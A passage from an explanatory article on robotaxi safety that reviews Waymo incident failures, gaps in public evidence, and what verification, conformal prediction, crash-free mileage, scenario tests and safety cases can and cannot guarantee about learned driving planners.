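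The car wrongly pulled over because its software had misinterpreted the crash. The choice of fallback therefore has to be based on what actually happened, since a perception error can make a normally sensible manoeuvre dangerous. After a collision, a car should stay where it is if it cannot rule out that a person is underneath it.

### What failed in each case

The table sorts the cases by the earliest failure that the public evidence supports, except that the flood appears twice because both the ODD and the plan seem to have been at fault.

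| What failed | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The ODD lacked a suitable limit | San Antonio flood | Waymo excluded more times and places on the same day |
| The car did not detect the condition | Phoenix ramp closures | The cars did not recognise the signs |
| The car lost track of the condition | Officer directing traffic | The car moved off when traffic hid the officer |
| The car detected the condition but planned badly | San Antonio flood | It slowed for the water and went on |
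| | School buses, autumn 2025 | The cars stopped or slowed, then left too soon |
| Detection, planning or both | Bay Area construction zones, May 2026 | Waymo's "and/or" |
| The fallback caused harm | Power cut | Cars stopped in and before junctions |
| | San Francisco floods | Cars blocked streets, though some may have been disabled |
| | Cruise collision | The car dragged the pedestrian while pulling over |

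Waymo does not publish its full ODD, so other cases may belong in the first row. Dark traffic lights are a likely candidate. The table leaves out a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough, but nothing published so far suggests it was at the edge of its ODD.

A better ODD monitor would have helped most in Phoenix, where the cars missed the closures. It would have helped less in San Antonio, where the car already had the information it needed and the developer had to connect the detection to a response that the planner could not override. Waymo did something similar in its school-bus remedy, changing the software so that keeping out of another vehicle's way no longer took priority over staying stopped for the bus.

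Waymo's vehicles again had trouble with floods, closed lanes and school buses after the company had tried to fix each problem. Each fix may have covered only the situation in which the failure had appeared. For example, a planner that learns to respect one arrangement of cones may still misread another. However, public cases overstate how often fixes fail, because successful fixes attract little attention.

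In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, safety researcher Koopman asks what other problems Waymo has fixed quickly without a recall. The school-bus filing gives his question some weight, since Waymo began installing that fix in early November 2025 and decided on a recall only in December. Fixing a known fault quickly is still better than leaving it in place during deliberations, but without a filing, outsiders cannot check whether the fix worked.

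### Gaps in the evidence

Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank in its US recall reports on floods, construction zones and school buses, although it explained the mechanism elsewhere in the school bus report. The flood fault could lie in a learned planner, a hand-set threshold for water depth or a rule about braking on fast roads. Each would need a different remedy. The public documents do not show which one was responsible, so the incidents are good evidence about whole vehicles but weak evidence about learned planners.

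Waymo's share of the cases also reflects its size and where it operates. It runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States, and American rules make its recall reports public. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) notes that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, but gives no findings. News reports on the mass stoppage of Baidu's robotaxis in April 2026 are much less detailed than an American filing. A company may have few published incidents because its vehicles drive safely, because they drive little, or because it discloses little.

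Incident counts are unreliable even for a single company. The Austin school district documented 19 school-bus violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six, while Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour covered by its recall. These figures don't contradict one another, because they cover different periods and causes, but none is a complete count. NHTSA has a larger count but withheld it from its public filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Press coverage is no substitute for a complete count. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* lists ten reports on the November flooding, but six link to the same article.

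Companies also write the first reports of their own failures. Cruise later admitted that it had given NHTSA a false report of the 2023 collision, one that left out the dragging. Nothing suggests that Waymo has done the same, and its school-bus report includes an incident that Waymo found through its own monitoring and that led to no citation. But the Cruise case is a good reason for regulators to ask for logs and video as well as a written description.

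The largest gap in the public record is the ODD exits that vehicles handled well. If a robotaxi detects rising water, turns around and parks in a side street, nobody files a report. Suppose one fleet has 10,000 ODD exits a year and another has ten, and each mishandles five. Their public records could look the same, although the first fleet mishandles 0.05% of its exits and the second mishandles half. To tell them apart, a regulator would need to know how many exits each fleet had, including those the operator found only afterwards in the logs, and how each one ended.

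## What can be guaranteed about a learned planner?

Nobody can guarantee that a learned planner will drive safely on every street in its ODD. Developers can prove narrower statements, but these depend on assumptions that may not hold on the road. A verification tool can prove how a network responds to a precisely defined set of inputs. A statistical method can add a margin for error that is wide enough a known fraction of the time, as long as conditions stay the same. Crash-free miles put an upper limit on the crash rate, but a weak one for rare conditions such as heavy rain. A safety case combines these results into one argument, which the developer has to review after retraining the planner.

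### A guarantee and its conditions

A guarantee about a planner has the form

$$A\Rightarrow\varphi$$

where $A$ lists assumptions about the ODD, the car and other road users, and $\varphi$ is a safety property that follows from them. In the braking proofs described earlier, $A$ includes brakes that achieve 4 m/s² on a wet road, and $\varphi$ is that the robotaxi does not run into the car ahead. The overall chance of breaking the property then has two parts:

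$$\Pr(\text{not }\varphi)\le\Pr(\text{not }\varphi\mid A)+\Pr(\text{not }A)$$

Even a perfect proof rules out failures only when its assumptions hold. If they hold on 99.9% of trips, a fleet that makes a million trips a year still has about 1,000 that the proof does not cover, though most of those probably end safely.

The choice of the requirement $\varphi$ matters as much as the assumptions. For their automated parking system, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance require that the car not collide with a pedestrian unless its speed is zero. This still allows the car to stop somewhere dangerous, such as on a railway crossing.

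A guarantee also needs a time period. Zheng and colleagues define the goal of contingency planning as staying safe forever with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$. If a car has the same small chance of failing in every hour, it will eventually fail, so in practice $\epsilon$ has to refer to an hour or a trip. Even at a rate of one failure in 10 million hours, a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis each driving ten hours a day would have one or two failures a year, because it would log 14.6 million hours.

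### Where the risk comes from

An injury crash can happen inside the ODD, after an exit that the car failed to detect, or after a detected exit when the fallback fails. Per million miles, the total is

$$R=h_{\text{in}}+E\,u\,h_u+E\,(1-u)\,f\,h_f$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the rate of injury crashes inside the ODD, $E$ is the number of ODD exits, $u$ is the share of exits that the car fails to detect, and $f$ is the share of detected exits after which the fallback fails. The chance of an injury crash is $h_u$ after an undetected exit and $h_f$ after a failed fallback.

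All the numbers below are invented. They assume that $h_u$ is 2% and $h_f$ is 5%:

| | Dry city | City with sudden storms | Stormy city, better monitor, few places to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD exits per million miles | 200 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of exits undetected | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| Share of fallbacks that fail | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Injury crashes inside the ODD | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Injury crashes after undetected exits | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
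| Injury crashes after failed fallbacks | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.98 |
| **Total per million miles** | **0.80** | **5.40** | **2.88** |

In the dry city, most of the risk comes from ordinary driving, so the developer should improve the planner. In the city with sudden storms, halving the crash rate inside the ODD would reduce the total by less than 5%, while halving the share of undetected exits would reduce it by 36%. Where there are few places to stop, failed fallbacks cause more than two thirds of the injury crashes even though only 2% of fallbacks fail.

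Crash data give a rough idea of $h_{\text{in}}$. Outsiders cannot estimate the other two terms without public counts of ODD exits. A proof about the planner's behaviour inside the ODD does not reduce either of those two terms.

### What a tool can prove about a network

A test shows how a network responds to one input. Formal verification proves a statement about every input in a set $X$, including inputs that nobody has tried:

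$$f(x)\in Y\quad\text{for every }x\in X$$

Suppose a tiny network plans a speed $v$, in metres per second, from the distance $d$ to an obstacle, in metres. It has two units, $h_1=\max(0,d-10)$ and $h_2=\max(0,d-20)$, and its output is $v=h_1-h_2$. The developer wants to prove that $v$ never exceeds 15 when $d$ is between 20 and 30. A simple tool would work as follows:

1. Find the range of each unit. Here $h_1$ lies between 10 and 20, and $h_2$ between 0 and 10.
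2. Combine the extremes. The largest possible difference is $20-0=20$, so the proof fails. In fact $v$ is always 10, but the tool has ignored the fact that both units depend on the same distance.
3. Split the range at 25 metres and repeat. The largest difference is now $15-0=15$ in the nearer half and $20-5=15$ in the farther half, so the proof succeeds for every distance from 20 to 30 metres.

Larger networks need many more splits. Each unit of this kind is either on or off, so 50 units whose state the tool cannot determine in advance have $2^{50}$ combinations, about a million billion. Good tools rule out most of them without checking each one.

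Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the organisers again ran every tool on the same type of hardware to compare speed and the ability to handle larger problems.

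The number of parameters is a poor guide to what verification tools can handle, because a large network can be easier to verify than a small one if the set of inputs is narrow enough. A long-standing benchmark comes from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks each have five inputs and 300 hidden units. The 2022 competition included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the test problems for it allowed only a single pixel to change.

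For image networks, a proof usually covers every image that differs from a particular photograph by no more than a small amount at each pixel. This includes slight sensor noise, but not the same street with a pedestrian one metre further left, because moving the pedestrian changes many pixels by much more than that.

To prove something about the whole ODD, the developer would need the set of all sensor readings that streets in the ODD could produce. The robotaxi's five conditions do not determine where cars are parked, what people are wearing or how wet asphalt reflects a shop sign. No known formula separates images of such streets from all other images, and a model trained to separate them would need its own proof. The correct output also varies between scenes, since the car should brake for a person but not for a poster of one.

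Developers can still prove useful statements about smaller sets of inputs. If a planner receives a list of objects instead of images, a tool could check that the planner brakes for every stationary lorry between 20 and 60 metres ahead, at every speed from 5 to 15 m/s. The proof assumes that perception has located the lorry correctly. It also covers only one plan, so a proof about a whole manoeuvre must include the car's movement and every later plan.

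### A margin for error

Conformal prediction makes a weaker promise, but it works with a network of any size because it needs only the network's past errors. Suppose the robotaxi predicts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. The developer collects $n$ cases that played no part in training and measures the error $s_i$ of each prediction in metres. The margin $q$ is the $k$th smallest error, where

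$$k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,\qquad\Pr(s_{\text{new}}\le q)\ge1-\alpha$$

With 19 cases and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$ of 10%, $k$ is 18. If the three largest errors are 1.2, 1.4 and 2.3 metres, the 18th smallest is 1.4 metres. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 19, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being 1.4 metres or less. A safety filter could then keep the car out of a circle with a radius of 1.4 metres around the predicted position.

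A finite margin needs at least 99 cases at 99% confidence and 99,999 at 99.999%. The cases should come from separate scenes, because consecutive frames are not independent. The guarantee also applies to only one prediction at a time. With ten pedestrians and a 10% miss rate for each, at least one could be outside their circle every time. The developer would need 99% coverage for each pedestrian to guarantee covering all ten 90% of the time.

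The guarantee holds on average over all conditions, so coverage can be low in rare ones. If heavy rain makes up 1% of cases, a margin that covers 91% of the other cases and none of the heavy-rain cases still covers 90% overall. The developer can calibrate the margin separately for heavy rain, but this requires enough heavy-rain cases to calibrate on.

At an ODD exit, the new cases no longer resemble the calibration data. If half the errors in a cloudburst exceed 1.4 metres, the circle covers only 50% of pedestrians, while the software still assumes 90%. There is a general limit on the loss. Let $d$ be the largest difference that the change in conditions makes to the probability of any event. The coverage is then at least

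$$1-\alpha-d$$

For $d=0.4$, that is 50%. Estimating $d$ takes data from outside the ODD, which the developer may not have.

Adaptive conformal prediction recovers part of the promise by adjusting the margin during the drive. After each prediction, it updates the miss rate that it uses to choose the next margin:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and $\gamma=0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045, which widens the next circle, and a success raises it by 0.005. Three misses in a row take it from 0.1 to below zero. The circle then covers the whole street, and the filter has to stop the car.

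This version does not assume that new data resemble old data. Over $T$ predictions, with these settings, the actual miss rate is within $19/T$ of the target. That is 1.9 percentage points for 1,000 predictions and 19 points for 100, so up to 29% of 100 predictions could miss. At ten predictions a second, 100 predictions take ten seconds, and the misses may all come just after the exit, when the car most needs the margin. The car also has to wait two seconds to find out where each pedestrian went.

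### What miles without a crash show

Mileage gives evidence about the whole car without any model of its software. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence:

$$\lambda=\frac{-\ln0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n$$

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Their preprint comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. By the formula, the fatal crash rate could still be as high as 0.06 per million miles, almost three times the rate of about 0.022 for human drivers in the same places. Bringing that limit down to the human rate would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

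If heavy rain makes up 1% of the miles, the fleet has driven only 500,000 miles in it. The limit for heavy rain is then 6 fatal crashes per million miles, 100 times weaker than the limit for all conditions. To bring that limit down to the average human rate, the fleet would have to drive 13.6 billion miles in total without a fatal crash in heavy rain.

Counts of wet-road crashes do not fill this gap. In the data that Teoh and colleagues analysed, two of Waymo's 64 crashes (3.1%) happened on wet roads, compared with 4.9% of human drivers' crashes. They had no mileage by weather, so the lower share could mean that Waymo drives well in the wet or that it drives in the wet less often. Waymo's comparison provides no limit for snow, because the cities in it get no appreciable snowfall.

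### Crash rates of a service

Injury crashes are common enough to compare driverless cars directly with human drivers. The latest peer-reviewed study is *Do time of day and day of week matter when comparing Waymo's* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, which covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* has accepted it.

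The study matches human driving to Waymo's by place, hour and day of the week. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo drives proportionally more at night than people do. Scanlon and colleagues found these differences from the matched human rate on ordinary streets:

| Crash outcome | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% lower | 77% to 88% lower |
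| Airbag deployment | 86% lower | 80% to 93% lower |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% lower | 78% to 100% lower |

The matching raises the human rate by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 69% to 75%. For serious injuries, the difference was statistically significant at only some times of day, mostly between midnight and 4 a.m.

These results all come from Waymo's own researchers, so the independent study by Teoh and colleagues is a useful check. They read descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on only two crashes.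 Waymo's cars also had slightly more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers, but there were only three such crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to more than three times as high.

These percentages depend on an uncertain human crash rate. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Unlike Teoh and colleagues, Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's reduction would be smaller with a lower human rate, though its own crash count would also fall under Teoh and colleagues' stricter definition.

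CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) raises another possible objection, that robotaxis are new cars while many human-driven cars are old. An insurance study of 25.3 million miles had already addressed this. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars with modern driver assistance.

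Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's service has caused far fewer injuries per mile than human driving in the same cities. They measure the service as Waymo operates it, with its chosen streets, pauses for bad weather, remote staff, trajectory checks and software fixes. A weak planner could still do well if the other safeguards caught its mistakes. The results also depend on other drivers. Waymo's updated figures to June 2026 show 97% fewer single-vehicle crashes with injuries than expected, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, which include some where another driver hit the robotaxi from behind.

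Tests of a planner alone can give very different crash rates. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic with perfect perception. The planner crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. It isn't Waymo's planner or mainly a learned one, and the simulator may exaggerate the danger, but no comparable public figure exists for the planner in a commercial robotaxi.

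Other companies' services are also harder to assess because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. This comparison can show that relatively few of a company's crashes happen at junctions, but not whether its cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

### Tests of chosen scenarios

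A developer can test rare conditions, such as rain, on a track or in simulation instead of waiting for them to occur, and report how many combinations of ODD attributes the tests covered. High coverage makes it less likely that the developer has overlooked a whole type of situation, but it does not give a failure rate, because each combination includes many different scenes.

A failure rate requires repeated tests in random scenes from the same conditions. If the car passes $n$ tests without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below $p$ once

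$$(1-p)^n\le0.05$$

Showing with 95% confidence that a planner's failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 independent tests with no failures. If one test fails, the total rises to about 4,740. A simulator can quickly run this many tests in heavy rain, even if such rain makes up only 1% of real driving. The result applies to real rain only to the extent that simulated rain affects the car in the same way.

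Even if the planner passes, a fleet that handled 1,000 junctions a day in heavy rain at this failure rate would make about one mistake a day. If the developer fixes each failure and then repeats the same tests, a perfect score may only show that the planner has learned those scenes, so the final test needs new ones.

Some developers also measure how many of a network's neurons their tests activate. Wiesbrock considers such measures useful for finding systematic errors but not proof that the system is reliable. To prove reliability, the tests have to be representative of the ODD, or the developer has to weight the results.

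### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Three documents guide developers who build a safety case for a learned driving system:

- **UL 4600**, a standard from 2020, covers the whole autonomous product. It lists topics that the argument must address, but does not set a maximum crash rate.
- **AMLAS**, guidance from the University of York published in 2021, covers the learned component, from its safety requirements and training data to verification and deployment.
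- **ISO/PAS 8800**, from 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles and supplements older standards on faults and on the limits of sensors and software.

None of them makes a partial proof stronger. They require the developer to explain what each piece of evidence supports and which assumptions it needs. For the invented robotaxi, part of the argument might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
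|---|---|---|
| The car drives safely inside its ODD | Crash rates, scenario tests and the braking proof | Tests resemble the service, and the brakes achieve 4 m/s² in the wet |
| The monitor detects exits in time | Staged floods, and driving logs compared with weather records | Staged floods look like real ones to the sensors |
| The fallback brings the car to a safe place | Track tests and records of stops in service | A suitable place is within reach |

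Strong evidence for one claim cannot make up for weak evidence for another. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the three claims, the chance that all of them are true could be as low as 85%.

Critics such as Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, have argued for years that a safety case encourages its writers to look for evidence that they are right. A British inquiry reached a similar conclusion about the Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had largely assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe, and they missed the serious fire risk.

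Supporters reply that this was a badly prepared safety case, and that reviewers should be independent and try to disprove the claims. Under UL 4600, developers should also choose measurements that would reveal a false claim in service. For example, if the robotaxi's developer claims that the monitor detects 99% of floods, it should search its driving logs for floods that the monitor missed. This is a good answer if somebody outside the company can see how many were missed. Researchers can reproduce Waymo's crash comparison from public data, but Waymo uses its safety case, not that comparison, to decide whether its system is ready.

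Researchers also disagree about whether to quantify confidence in a safety argument. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance found that an earlier safety case for their parking system had no measure of confidence, and they used their Bayesian network to add one. This makes it easier to identify weak evidence. But some of the inputs are expert judgements, and a precise result can make them look like measurements.

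### Retraining reopens the argument

A proof about a network applies only to its exact parameters, so the developer has to run the verification tool again after retraining. The developer also has to recompute conformal margins from the new model's errors and repeat scenario tests throughout the ODD, because a change that helps in one place can do harm in another, as the school bus failures showed. The braking proof still holds because it never depended on the planner's training, but the new planner may take the car into situations where the proof's assumptions fail more often.

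Mileage is the hardest evidence to replace. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 92 million miles, or about 15 million a month, in the four cities for which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* gives an earlier total. A software version used for two months would drive about 30 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes, the upper limit on that version's fatal crash rate would be 0.1 per million miles, more than four times the human rate. For heavy rain, the limit would be 10 per million miles.

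It would be too strict to ignore all earlier mileage, since successive versions usually have much in common. Insurers face a similar problem when a client's circumstances change, and they often use credibility weighting. A common form combines the crash rate $r_{\text{new}}$ from $n$ miles with the new version and the rate $r_{\text{old}}$ from earlier versions:

$$r=Z\,r_{\text{new}}+(1-Z)\,r_{\text{old}},\qquad Z=\frac{n}{n+k}$$

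If $k$ is 10 million miles, the new version's own record counts for 17% after 2 million miles and 75% after 30 million. The choice of $k$ reflects how much the two versions could differ, which the size of the software change does not reveal. A developer that expects the new planner to behave much like the old one will choose a large $k$, and will therefore take longer to notice if that expectation is wrong.

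A developer can first install the new planner in a tenth of its cars. This reduces the harm if the new planner is worse than the old one, but the developer also gathers evidence ten times more slowly. After two months, those cars would have driven 3 million miles, about 30,000 of them in heavy rain.
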